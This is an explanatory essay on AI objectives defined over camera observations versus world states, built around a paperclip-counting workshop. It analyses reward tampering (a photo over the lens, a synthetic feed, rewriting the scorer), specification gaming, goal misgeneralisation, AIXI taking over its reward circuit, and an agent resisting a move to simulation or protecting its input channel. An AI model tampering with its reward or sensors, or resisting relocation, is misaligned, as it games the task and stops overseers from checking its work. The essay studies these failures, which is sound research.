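# Objectives defined over what an AI system perceives, and the world states they favour

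## What it means to score a system on what it perceives

An AI system acts on what its sensors deliver, but the people who build it usually care about the world beyond those sensors. They can define its objective in terms of either. A perceptual objective depends only on sensor data, such as the number of paperclips in a camera image, while an environmental objective depends on the state of the world, such as the number of paperclips that exist. In ordinary conditions, scores on the two objectives mostly agree, so a good sensor reading is a fair sign of a good result. AI safety researchers study when they disagree, in particular because a capable system may be able to produce the good reading without the good result.

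For example, a robot arm in a workshop might bend steel wire into paperclips and drop them on a tray. A camera above the tray sends an image to a computer several times a second. A program counts the paperclips in each image, and the count is the system's score at that moment. Clips that fall on the floor add nothing to the score, and neither do the boxes of clips on the shelf behind the camera. A clip too weak to hold two sheets together adds as much as a good one.

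### Agents, states and observations

The vocabulary for such set-ups comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The system that acts is the agent. At each time step it takes an action, *a*, such as closing the gripper, bending a wire or swinging the arm up towards the camera. The world state, *s*, is a complete description of the world at that moment. How much it must include depends on the job. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the positions of the dirt and the furniture may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, whereas for an agent at work in the wider world the state may have to cover the entire universe. In the workshop the state includes the camera, its cable and the computer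 that runs the agent, since the arm might reach any of them.

An observation, *o*, is what the system receives through its sensors, which here is one camera image. The observation function, *O*, maps each world state, *s*, to the observation it produces, so *O(s) = o*. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the same notation and also allows for noisy sensors, where a state produces each possible observation with some probability.

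The agent cannot change *O*, because the state includes the camera. If the arm props a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens, the state changes, and *O* gives the image for the new state. Everitt and colleagues likewise observe that when a picture is held up to a camera, the camera still shows what is in front of it. The trouble is that the photograph breaks a narrower relation, between the image and the features of the state that matter for the task, which in the workshop are the clips on the tray.

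An agent works under partial observability when its observations don't fully determine the state. A card player, who sees only one hand and must guess at the others, is in this position, and so is an agent in the workshop. A heap of twelve clips may look like nine in the image, and the image is the same whether the shelf behind the camera holds ten boxes or none, so many states can produce the same observation. Memory makes up for some of this, since an agent with a record of twelve drops and no removals has good reason to believe the heap holds twelve. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard treatment of how to choose the best actions in such conditions.

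Reward, *R*, is the number that a training process or an environment assigns to behaviour at each step. In the workshop it is the count. A policy, written π, is a rule for acting: given what the agent has observed so far, it supplies the next action, or a probability for each action. To compare policies one adds up the rewards along the way, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

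*G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …*

If three successive images show 2, 5 and 9 clips, the total is 16 with no discount (γ = 1) and 13.79 with γ = 0.9. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the value of a policy is its average total. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in the given environment. A policy can therefore be optimal for the count even if the workshop produces nothing anyone could use.

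### Perceptual and environmental objectives

A perceptual objective has the form *R(s) = f(O(s))*, where *f* is the scoring rule (the counting program in the workshop example). The state affects the score only through the observation it produces. An environmental objective has the form *R(s) = g(s)*, where *g* may depend on anything in the state, including things no sensor detects. Adding a second camera, or replacing one image with a minute of video, gives the scoring rule more information, but the objective is still perceptual.

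Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an undated article on a reference site that covers AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), explains the contrast with a piece of fruit. The designer wants an AI to put one apricot on a plate. The AI receives video of the room and a reward signal from a person, who presses a button on seeing an apricot on the plate. As long as the signal arrives exactly when a real apricot lies there, learning to get the signal and learning to deliver the apricot come to the same thing. Arbital lists four ways in which they may come apart:

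- The AI makes cheap imitation apricots that the person takes for real ones.
- The AI gets hold of the physical button.
- The AI changes how a press of the button translates into the signal it receives.
- The AI takes over the channel that carries the reward signal.

The signal travels along a chain, from the plate to the person's judgement, then to the button, the wiring and the AI's input, and each entry on the list breaks in at a different link. An imitation apricot still needs a plate and someone to look at it. An AI that controls the channel needs neither. Arbital treats all four as one problem all the same. The designer meant there to be a single effective way to produce the signal, namely a real apricot, and an agent with more options has other ways. The argument therefore depends on what the agent can do. A machine that can only move fruit about gives its designer little to worry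 about, and Arbital's conclusion is about growth: a reward button will not go on working as agents become more capable. (The article goes on to a toy problem and two proposals for directing an agent at the apricot itself.)

The workshop also has a chain, which runs from the tray to the lens, the image, the counting program and the score. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent may interfere with such a chain. It may tamper with the function that computes the reward, for example by rewriting the counting program so that it always returns a million. Or it may tamper with the input to that function, as with the photograph in front of the lens. Unlike rewriting the program, the photograph raises the score by changing the image, while the program still works correctly. An objective defined over images can therefore favour the photograph even if nobody can alter the program.

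Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes the classic paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its objective is environmental. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* defines it as an agent that chooses the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips existing, so it counts a paperclip in a sealed box but not a photograph of one. A system that counts the paperclips in view would miss the one in the box and count a good photograph of a paperclip as much as a real one.

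### Why designers score images anyway

A designer who wants clips on the tray would prefer to score the system on the number of clips there, but no program can read that number directly from the world. The system receives only observations, so any score a machine computes during the work has to start from them. Images are at least practical for this, because a program can process thousands of them a day without supervision.

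Unlike the real world, a simulator stores the positions and contacts of its objects in memory, so a few lines of code can look up the true state. This makes an environmental objective easy to score. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, and could check success by reading off whether that drawer had moved at least 54 millimetres.

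Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, predict rewards from camera images because a reward that tracks progress through a robot task usually requires state information that only a simulator offers. Their model takes two images and a short description of the goal, and returns a single number. They trained it largely on simulated tasks, where the true reward was available, by showing it pairs of moments and correcting it when it gave the higher number to the moment with the lower true reward. The image score is in effect a learned stand-in for a state score. When the true rewards of two moments differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalised scale, the model ordered more than 80% of the pairs correctly. Accuracy fell for larger differences, which Krack and colleagues attribute to moments that look alike but differ sharply in reward. Partial observability reduces accuracy here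 even without tampering. The model cannot, for instance, pick out the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper.

A person could do the scoring instead, and the objective would still be perceptual, because a person also judges by what is in view. But people are slow, and training takes many attempts. One run in the main experiments of Luo and colleagues took 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or about 5,000 in all. Much recent work therefore uses models that process both images and text as automatic judges. *RoboReward* (Lee and Wagenmaker, 2026) tested a range of these models on real-robot tasks and found none that did well across all the tasks. Its own model, trained for the purpose, narrowed but did not close the gap with rewards supplied by people.

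Luo and colleagues show that the substitution can make one kind of failure more common even as success improves. They fine-tuned their drawer-opening robot against Robometer, a learned model that estimates success from eight video frames. The share of attempts that opened the right drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. The share that failed the task and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When they instead used the simulator's record of task completion as the score, the same training raised success by 13.9 points and left the share of wrong-drawer failures about the same. The robot did not interfere with a camera in either case. The frames showed the wrong drawer sliding open, and Robometer scored them highly because an opening drawer looks like progress. The fault therefore lay in the scoring rule *f*, and a better model scoring the same frames could in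 principle correct it. Information missing from the image is a harder problem, because no scoring rule applied to an image can detect a difference that the image does not contain.

### The score, the pursued objective and the intention

People use "the system's objective" for three different things. In the workshop, the designer's intention is a tray of usable paperclips, and the training score is the number of paperclips in the image. The pursued objective is whatever outcome the trained system steers towards, including in situations that never came up in training. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw a similar distinction between what a designer wants, the proxy the designer writes down, and what the system actually does. Their example is a robot that should carry a mug across a room without breaking anything, for which the designer might write a formula that rewards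 distance from other objects and penalises delay. Their last level is behaviour, which can be observed, whereas a pursued objective has to be inferred from behaviour that often fits several objectives.

If a designer specifies the wrong objective, a system can score well without doing what the designer intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term specification gaming for failures in which a flawed reward function or flawed training data gives the system an incentive its designers did not want. Rudner and Toner mention the case of a boat in a racing video game that earned the most points by circling in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race. Scoring a system on a paperclip count that a photograph can raise is the same kind of flaw.

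A system can learn to pursue a different objective from the one it is scored on, even when the score is exactly right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent in a video game received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, which was what its designers wanted. During training the coin always lay in the same place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned to go to the end of the level. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an objective that fits everything in training but differs from the intended one elsewhere.

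In the workshop, then, training on the camera score does not by itself produce a system that pursues camera images. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is not by definition what a trained system pursues, because in training it only makes some actions more likely in some situations. If the clips lay on the tray in plain view throughout training, a system would have earned a high score whether it pursued the number of clips in the image, the number of clips on the tray, or the number of wires bent, so the training record does not show which of these the system pursues. The same would be true if the training score had been the true number of clips, provided the image had always agreed with it.

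Suppose someone leaves a photograph of five hundred paperclips next to the tray. A system that pursues the image count has a reason to slide the photograph under the lens, but a system that pursues clips on the tray does not, because the photograph adds none.

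## How a score for observations becomes a ranking of world states

The counting program in the workshop takes only images, but together with the observation function it also gives a number to every state of the workshop. Let *U(o)* be the score of an observation *o*. When the score depends on one image at a time, *U* is simply the scoring rule *f*. To score a state *s*, find the observation it produces, *O(s)*, and look up that observation's score:

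*V(s) = U(O(s))*

State *s* ranks above state *s′* if *V(s) > V(s′)*, and the two tie if the values are equal. This ranking, called the induced preference, covers drawers and cables even if the designer never thought about them, because every state that produces an image has a score. "Preference" here means only the ordering, which a trained system may or may not act on.

### Observation classes and forced ties

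States that produce the same observation form an observation class. If *O(s) = O(s′)*, then *U(O(s)) = U(O(s′))*, so the two states tie in the ranking. This is true for any *U*, from a crude counting program to the best possible image evaluator.

Other ties depend on the choice of *U*. Forty clips in a heap and forty clips in a neat row give different images with the same count, and a designer who prefers neat rows can change *U* to reward them. But no change to *U* can give different scores to two world states in the same observation class, so a perceptual objective can exactly reproduce an environmental objective *g* only if *g* has a single value within each class. The number of clips in a closed drawer does not meet this condition, because it can change while the observation stays the same.

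Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, study which sensors an agent needs for its task. One of their examples has five positions in a row, with the goal in the middle. The agent observes how far it is from the goal but not on which side, so the two positions next to the goal form one observation class and the two ends form another. An agent that always takes the same action on the same observation may never reach the goal, because a step to the right brings it closer only from the left side.

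### Noisy sensors and whole histories

If the sensor is noisy, let *P(o|s)* be the probability that state *s* produces observation *o*. The score of the state is then an average, weighted by these probabilities:

*V(s) = Σₒ P(o|s) U(o)*

Suppose a loose cable turns one image in ten black, and the program counts no clips in a black image. A state with 40 clips on the tray and the loose cable scores 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36. A state with 38 clips and a secure cable scores 38 and ranks higher. The condition of the sensor therefore affects the ranking even when nobody has tampered with anything.

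Two states are now guaranteed to tie only if they produce every observation with the same probability. A tray of 36 clips with a sound cable also scores 36, but that tie depends on how the program scores its counts. If the program squared them, the loose-cable state would score 1,440 and the other 1,296. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, call the grouping of states with identical observation probabilities an observability partition. They study how an agent can learn the workings of something with hidden parts, such as a lock, and prove a limit on this learning by constructing two systems that work differently inside but give the same probabilities of observations for any sequence of actions. No amount of experience would tell an agent which of the two it had.

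A score can also apply to a whole history at once, in which case it ranks sequences of states:

*V(s₀, …, s_T) = U(O(s₀), …, O(s_T))*

The discounted total of image counts is a special case. With noisy sensors, we again take an average, this time over sequences of observations. Lang and colleagues compute the probability of each sequence by multiplying the probabilities of its observations.

Histories break some of the ties between single states. In the row of five positions, an agent that steps right and finds itself farther from the goal must have started to the right of it. A video in which the arm empties the drawer into a furnace differs from one in which it doesn't. But if the furnace is behind the camera, the two videos may be identical, and then the two histories also tie.

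*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a general-purpose agent that maximises reward, to agents that maximise other functions of their history. It proves that an optimal policy exists whenever the function is continuous. These histories include the agent's own actions as well as what it perceives, so the function could give a lower score to a history in which the arm slid a photograph under the lens, however good the images looked afterwards. It would still give the same score to any two histories with the same actions and observations.

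### Six states of the workshop

The table gives *V(s) = U(O(s))* for six states, where *U* is the image count. The drawer is closed and out of the camera's view.

| State | What the workshop contains | Count in the image | Clips that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 clips on the tray, 1,000 in the drawer | 40 | 1,040 |
| B | 40 clips on the tray, the drawer's 1,000 destroyed | 40 | 40 |
| C | All 1,040 clips in the drawer | 0 | 1,040 |
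| D | As A, but with the tray so close to the lens that only 25 clips fit in the frame | 25 | 1,040 |
| E | As A, but with a photograph of 500 clips over the lens | 500 | 1,040 |
| F | No clips at all, and a synthetic feed in place of the camera's | 10,000 | 0 |

The two measures rank the states as follows:

- By the count in the image: F > E > A = B > D > C
- By the clips that exist: A = C = D = E > B > F

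If the clips on the tray lie in the same places in A and B, the two states produce the same image and belong to one observation class. Destroying a thousand clips therefore doesn't lower the score, and no other way of scoring the image would change that. In C every clip is safe, but the score has fallen to zero because they are all in the drawer. In D the score is 15 points lower because a distance has changed. F has the highest score even though it contains no clips.

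Six states make fifteen pairs, and in nine of them one state has more clips than the other. The image count ranks seven of these nine pairs in the wrong order and ties A with B. It ranks only E and B correctly, and only by luck, since E scores higher because of the photograph and not because of the thousand clips in its drawer. A designer who cares only about clips on the tray would use a third ranking, with A, B, D and E tied at 40 and C and F at zero. F is therefore at the bottom whether the designer counts all clips or only those on the tray.

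These states are extreme cases. If the arm starts from A and drops one more clip on the tray in plain view, the image count rises to 41 and the number of clips that exist rises to 1,041. The two measures rise and fall together as long as the camera and the drawer stay as they are and the clips don't hide one another. A designer who tested the system only under those conditions would find nothing wrong with the score.

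A and B are also tied only at a single moment. The arm can raise later counts by moving clips from the drawer to the tray from A, but not from B. An agent that adds up future counts would therefore have a reason to spare the drawer, although the current image alone provides no such reason. Predicting what such an agent would do requires knowing which states it can reach from its current one.

### Turner's argument from reachable states

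Turner's *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019) centres on this dependence. Turner assumes an impossibly good reward function, which gives each image from the agent's camera the rating that a wise and moral person would give it after thinking for as long as they liked. Turner claims that even this person could not rate images well, because whether it is good to see a black image depends on what else is happening, and an image of people dying may be real or skilfully edited.

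A designer can assess a set of ratings by the behaviour it would lead to, which depends on the agent's options. Turner considers a reward that grows with the number of blue pixels in the image. An agent that can show itself a solid blue image will earn more by doing that forever than by looking at blue objects. If it can't, looking at blue objects may be the best it can do. Turner concludes that alignment is a property of a reward function in a particular environment, and that one can't establish it by examining the reward function alone.

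One of the replies to *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* gives a more everyday example. A designer wants an agent to gather all the blue blocks in a room, and rewards it for having blue in its observations. This may work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, because it can then fill the image with blue only by bringing the blocks together in front of the camera. It will not work well if the agent also has a paintbrush and blue paint. The paint changes neither *U* nor *O*, so the induced preference stays the same. That preference already ranked a wall painted blue above a pile of blocks, but without paint the agent had no way to produce one.

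Arbital's toy problem for the apricot has the same dependence. In the first phase, the designer restricts the agent to a narrow range of actions, within which the reward matches the goal. The restriction then ends, and the agent gains easier ways to get the reward without delivering the apricot. An agent trained by current methods would probably learn to deliver apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier ways later.

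In the workshop, the designer might bolt the arm down where it can't reach the camera or the cable, and lock away all photographs. This rules out E and F. But if the arm can still open the drawer, it can spread the thousand spare clips on the tray and raise the count from 40 to 1,040 (supposing they all fit in view) without making any. So besides protecting the camera, the designer has to check how each thing the arm can do would affect the image.

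### The conditions, and how strong the argument is

Turner's argument assumes a farsighted agent that can work out the optimal policy. A shortsighted agent, which cares only about the next image, has no reason to spend ten minutes fetching paint. The argument also assumes partial observability and a reward that depends only on the present observation. Turner thinks it still holds if the reward depends on the last several observations, unless their number is enormous, and expects the problem to ease when observations are detailed.

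Turner tentatively concludes that it could be impossible to find a reward function of this kind for which most optimal policies behave well. Replying to a reader, Turner explained that the concern is whether a good reward function exists at all, not just whether designers may pick a bad one. Turner gave the example of reward functions that add up the colour values in the camera image with fixed weights. According to Turner, every such function except the one that is always zero leads to disaster if AIXI maximises it.

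Turner doesn't prove that, and the forced ties don't prove it either. They mean that no score for single images can tell A from B, but it doesn't follow that an optimal policy would bring about B, since destroying the clips takes time and gains nothing. In a small enough environment, such as the room without paint, a simple score can have a good optimal policy. The pessimistic conclusion is therefore a conjecture about agents with very many options, and it becomes more plausible as the number of options grows.

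### When every state produces its own observation

Turner's argument fails in a fully observable environment, where different states always produce different observations. Every observation class then has exactly one member. For any environmental objective *g*, the designer can score each observation by the value of *g* in the one state that produces it, which makes *V* equal to *g*. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (2024) finds a similar pattern for an agent that should spread its visits over as many states as possible but can measure only the spread of its observations. The two spreads are not guaranteed to be close in general, but they are equal when the agent fully observes the states.

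A reader asked Turner whether an agent in a fully observable environment would still show itself blue images. An agent rewarded for blue pixels presumably would, if it could. Full observability guarantees that some better reward exists, but the designer still has to find it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any policy in such an environment, some reward function makes it optimal, and that a deterministic policy can be made the only optimal one. The proof uses a reward function that favours exactly the actions the policy takes, which is little help to a designer who doesn't already know the right policy.

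Even when the agent sees the whole state, rewards that depend only on the current step can't express some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions in each. The designer accepts any policy except the one that takes the second action in both states, and wants the three acceptable policies to be equally good. No such reward does this. For the three policies to be equally good, the second action must be as good as the first in each state, but then taking it in both is also optimal. The designer can rule out the bad policy by making the second action slightly worse in both states, but then the three acceptable policies are no longer equally good.

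Full observability is a very demanding condition for the workshop, because the image would have to change with the contents of the drawer, the state of the cable and everything else that matters. The condition cannot be met if the agent can feed the program any image it chooses, since each state with a real feed then has a counterpart in which a synthetic feed delivers the same image.

### Grading whole trajectories

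The argument also doesn't cover methods that grade whole trajectories (sequences of observations), as people do in one method Turner mentions, learning from human preferences. A person watching a video of state E coming about may notice the edge of the photograph sliding across the lens and give the video a low grade, even though the final image looks excellent. A reward for single images can't do this because it scores each image separately.

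In principle, a score for histories can match a reward on hidden states on average. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a post about agents that don't directly perceive what they are rewarded for, describes how to construct such a score. It starts with a reward on hidden states and a set of initial probabilities for how the world might work, then scores each history by the hidden reward one should expect given everything observed so far. Every policy has the same expected total under this score as under the hidden reward.

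The result depends on the initial probabilities. If they don't allow for photographs, an image of five hundred clips will count as strong evidence that there are five hundred clips. The post also describes a case in which two hidden states carry different rewards but no experiment can tell them apart, so the agent can never learn which action is right. Grading trajectories removes the restriction to the present observation, but a synthetic feed showing an entire ordinary working day would get the same grade as a real feed of such a day.

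### What Turner later withdrew

Turner has since marked the 2019 post as no longer endorsed, because it treats a reward function as specifying the agent's goal, and Turner now holds that a trained system need not pursue its reward. Turner also objects that real systems do not have optimal policies.

Both objections concern the step from optimal policies to trained systems and leave the mathematics of optimal policies intact. The function *V(s) = U(O(s))* still gives the same value to every state in an observation class, and whether the optimal policy for blue pixels gathers the blocks or paints the wall still depends on what the agent can reach. But it no longer follows that a system trained on blue pixels will paint the wall. A program that predicts the images each plan would lead to, and carries out the plan whose images contain the most blue, comes close to the agent Turner had in mind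 in 2019, but a network that learned to stack blocks because stacking earned reward may just keep stacking them.

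## Why the favoured world states have so little in common

State F, with its synthetic feed of 10,000 clips, has the highest image count of the six workshop states, but many other states would score just as well. The drawer could be full, the arm could lie in pieces on the floor or the roof could be missing, and the count would stay at 10,000 as long as the same feed arrived. These states need to have very little in common beyond the image that reaches the computer.

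A rough calculation shows that the image leaves most of the world state open. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, contains 24 million bits, so the workshop's possible states fall into at most 2 to the power of 24 million observation classes. But a one-terabyte disk in the workshop's computer stores 8 trillion bits, over 300,000 times as many, and the disk is only a small part of the world state. The image count is far coarser than the image, because it takes only whole values from 0 to 10,000 and so divides all possible states into at most 10,001 ranks.

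### Ties and distinctions that people would not make

An objective can give many different world states the same value without being faulty. The number of clips that exist is also the same whether the workshop is tidy or on fire, so a designer who wants the building to survive has to add that to the objective. This is always possible with an environmental objective, but it is possible with a perceptual objective only if the fire affects the image. The loss of the thousand clips in state B, for example, does not affect the image.

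The image count also gives different scores to states that people would treat as equal, such as A and D, which differ only in how close the tray is to the lens. Camera angle can have the same effect. In a heap of 40 clips, 22 might be visible from the side and 31 from above, so the score would change by nine if the camera slipped from one angle to the other.

A better scoring rule can remove some of these differences, since the designer can give different images the same score. But it can also give the same score to trays that hold different numbers of clips. Suppose the program gave the image in D 40 points instead of 25, to account for the clips outside the frame. It would then also give 40 points to a tray that stands just as close to the lens but holds only the 25 clips in view, because the two trays produce the same image.

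### Unseen clips and broken cameras

Clips outside the frame have no value of their own under the image count. State C, with every clip in the drawer, scores no better than if the arm had melted them all. If the designer sells paperclips, taking a box off the tray for a customer lowers the score as much as a theft would. Harm outside the frame, such as an injury to someone in the next room, does not change the score.

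An objective that counts the paperclips in a camera image also values a working camera. If someone leaves the lens cap on, the image is black, and a tray of forty clips scores zero, the same as an empty one. A person who wants paperclips would also regret a broken camera, because it makes the work harder to check, but wouldn't think the clips had gone. Under the image count, losing the camera is as bad as losing every clip in view, which may give an agent a reason to protect its input channel.

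Whether the objective favours a dead camera depends on the score the designer gives to a black image. Suppose a cleaning robot loses a point for every stain in view. A black image shows no stains, so a dead camera gets the highest possible score, the same as a spotless floor. The designer could give black images a very low score instead, but then a clean room with the lights off would get that low score too.

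### The best image may not show real clips

The counting program needs a square of 10 by 10 pixels to recognise a clip. The image has room for 100 such squares in each direction, so the highest possible count is 100 × 100 = 10,000. No heap reaches this number, because its clips hide one another. A single layer could reach it only if 10,000 clips lay in an exact grid that filled the frame, and the tray is much too small for that. A synthetic image can show a clip in every square, so F scores higher than any state the designer had in mind.

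A similar gap can open up with other scoring rules. Let *I* be the set of all possible images, and let *H* be the images that the workshop can produce with an unaltered camera and nothing fake in view. Since *H* is part of *I*,

*max U(o) over I ≥ max U(o) over H*

The two are equal only if at least one of the best images is an ordinary one. Turner's rewards add up the colour values of an image with fixed weights, so the best image has every positively weighted value as high as possible and every negatively weighted value at zero. If the weights vary irregularly from pixel to pixel, this image looks like coloured noise, which no ordinary scene resembles.

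The designer can close the gap by capping the count. If the count stops at 200, a tray with 200 clips in view gets the highest possible score, and an agent with such a tray gains nothing by moving to F. But the photograph of 500 clips in E gets the same score, so the objective still doesn't favour real clips over a fake.

### Real and simulated workshops

Suppose someone copies the agent's program to a data centre and connects it to a simulation of the workshop. Unlike a photograph placed in front of the lens, a good simulation responds to the agent's actions, so when the agent closes the simulated gripper, the next image shows it closed. If the simulation supplies the same images as the workshop for every sequence of actions, every policy gets the same score in both, even though the simulation contains no steel.

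An agent that wanted real paperclips couldn't tell the real world from a convincing simulation by looking. But if it learned that someone was about to move it to a simulation, it would have a reason to object, because the move would end its production of clips. An agent that wanted only certain images would have no such reason. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents by whether they value states of the environment, observations, their own internal states or their actions. One of its observation-based agents is a "virtual reality bot", which wants to build itself a perfect virtual environment. The paper also puts people who would enter the experience machine in this group.

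Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in 1974, in what became the classic argument that people care about more than experience. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine provides any experiences one likes for the rest of one's life, and its users forget that they have entered it. Most people decline. Weijers found that 84% of participants did so in a test of the 1974 version, and among the philosophers in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 77% would not enter and 13% would. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they had spent their whole life so far in the machine. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose to return to reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when they were in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were a multi-millionaire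 artist in Monaco. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to risk aversion and to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. These results weaken the argument that people who refuse the machine must value reality. They don't show that people value only experience, since about half of the students were willing to give up the only life they knew for an unknown real one.

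### AIXI and preference solipsism

The same issue arises in the debate about AIXI, the idealised reward-maximising agent. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger recalls three signs that AIXI is a poor foundation for artificial intelligence. One is "preference solipsism", which means that an agent's ultimate values all concern its own state. AIXI's ultimate values all concern the reward it receives on its input channel.

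In each cycle, AIXI receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have produced its percepts so far in response to its actions, and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, so that simpler explanations get more weight. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out this procedure in full, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. The programs may describe workshops, cameras and people in great detail, but they affect AIXI's choice only through the rewards they predict.

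Bensinger considers what happens when such an agent learns about the circuit that registers its rewards. The state of this circuit predicts the reward better than anything outside does, because outside events affect the reward only through it. The agent can therefore get reward more reliably by tampering with the circuit than by doing what its programmers meant to reward. Bensinger accepts that tampering is not a mistake by the agent's own standards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which looks for an agent without such ambitions, agrees that taking over the reward is "the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

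Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on Bensinger's argument. One accepts that AIXI may learn to hack its reward signal, and compares this to people taking drugs. This specialist cares more about whether a designer who controls the reward can still get AIXI to do what they want. The specialist says the designer can at first, much as adults teach children, by giving AIXI very bad rewards whenever it tries to hack the signal. AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational, so it may settle on a view of the world that fits everything it has seen but that different actions would prove wrong. The specialist thinks there are ways to keep control of AIXI indefinitely, but that doing so might be very hard in practice over long periods.

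Bensinger and the specialist therefore agree about what AIXI values but disagree about whether people can manage an agent with those values. The specialist's method works only as long as AIXI can't permanently take over the reward channel, or underestimates its chances of doing so. The method doesn't change how AIXI ranks a state in which it has taken over the channel.

They also disagree about death. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't foresee its own end, because all its hypotheses are about further percepts, and that it might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens. The specialist replies that an end to all observations is no different in practice from an endless black image with a fixed reward, and AIXI can consider that possibility. The fixed reward might be the worst possible one or a neutral one. As with the lens cap, how bad the outcome is for AIXI depends on the number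 that goes with a black image. (The specialist adds that AIXI might not learn the danger of anvils in time, but that the same goes for any agent that learns, including people.)

AIXI is solipsistic because its objective is defined over its input channel, and giving it a better picture of its place in the world doesn't change that. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as standing outside its environment, like a person who plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. They study a variant, joint AIXI, which allows that the same rules may explain both its actions and its percepts. This changes the agent's beliefs, and they prove some results about when it can still learn how its environment works. But joint AIXI still chooses its actions to maximise the reward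 it receives. Conversely, Bensinger grants that one could build a dualist agent that wants paperclips to exist.

### Whether a simple device prefers anything

AIXI compares possible futures, but many machines don't. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser wherever enough blue appears in the image. If a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot fires at the hologram every time and ignores the projector, although anyone watching would have thought it wanted to rid the world of blue objects. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot doesn't prevent this or correct for it, and starts shooting at yellow things. Adding a module with human-level intelligence doesn't change this behaviour as long as the original program still controls the laser. Alexander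 concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

An observer can still calculate an induced preference for the robot by scoring each image on how little blue it contains. The resulting ranking favours a state in which blue objects surround the robot and an inverting lens makes them all look yellow. The robot doesn't try to bring this state about because, as one reply to Alexander explains, its decisions don't depend on how they would affect the future. For a device of this kind, the ranking is the observer's construction and predicts little about what the device will do in a new situation.

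In another reply, Wei Dai imagines a robot that behaves in the same way but looks ahead. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, expects any blue cell to change colour when it fires, and chooses its actions to reduce the number of blue cells. A further reply notes that this robot could also alter its camera so that less blue appeared in the grid, which would serve its objective equally well unless that objective required the grid to match reality. Someone else suggests that it would look for a mirror and fire at its own camera so that it never saw blue again. Both plans require a robot that can predict what a change to its camera would do. Wei Dai's robot can't represent either plan, because its model contains only coloured cells.

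Thermostats are harder to classify. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* finds it a strain to describe a thermostat as wanting a certain room temperature, because it responds only to a tiny region around its sensor. One could instead say that it wants a certain reading or a certain internal state. Each reading corresponds to exactly one internal state, so neither description is simpler, and it is hard to see what could decide between them.

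### Does every objective look strange in some vocabulary?

A sceptic might object that whether states have much in common depends on how we describe them, and that any set of states looks uniform when described in terms chosen to fit it. The states in which the image shows 10,000 clips seem to have little in common if we list them by what the workshop contains. But so do the states in which a thousand clips exist if we list them by their images, which include full trays, empty trays and black frames.

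One way to test this is to ask how long a description each set needs. The answer depends on the language, but only to a limited extent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a standard theorem about the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Changing the universal machine that runs the programs changes this length by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines' languages. The constant can be large compared with a short description, so the choice of language can still affect which set counts as simpler. The theorem also applies only where a translation between the languages exists.

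In the workshop, descriptions of images can be translated into descriptions of physical things, but not the other way round. "The image shows 10,000 clips" is a short description in terms of images. To express it in physical terms, one can describe the camera and the counting program and then say that the count is 10,000, which is much shorter than listing every arrangement of photographs, screens and cables that would produce such an image. No description of images, however long, can pick out the states in which "a thousand clips exist" is true, because that statement may be true in one state and false in another that produces the same image.

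The favoured world states do have something in common, but stating it in a sentence requires mentioning the sensor or its output. A description that uses only the things people want from a workshop, such as clips, working tools and an undamaged building, becomes an open-ended list. This matters because the designer wanted a high count for the sake of the clips, and the image was only a way of checking on them.

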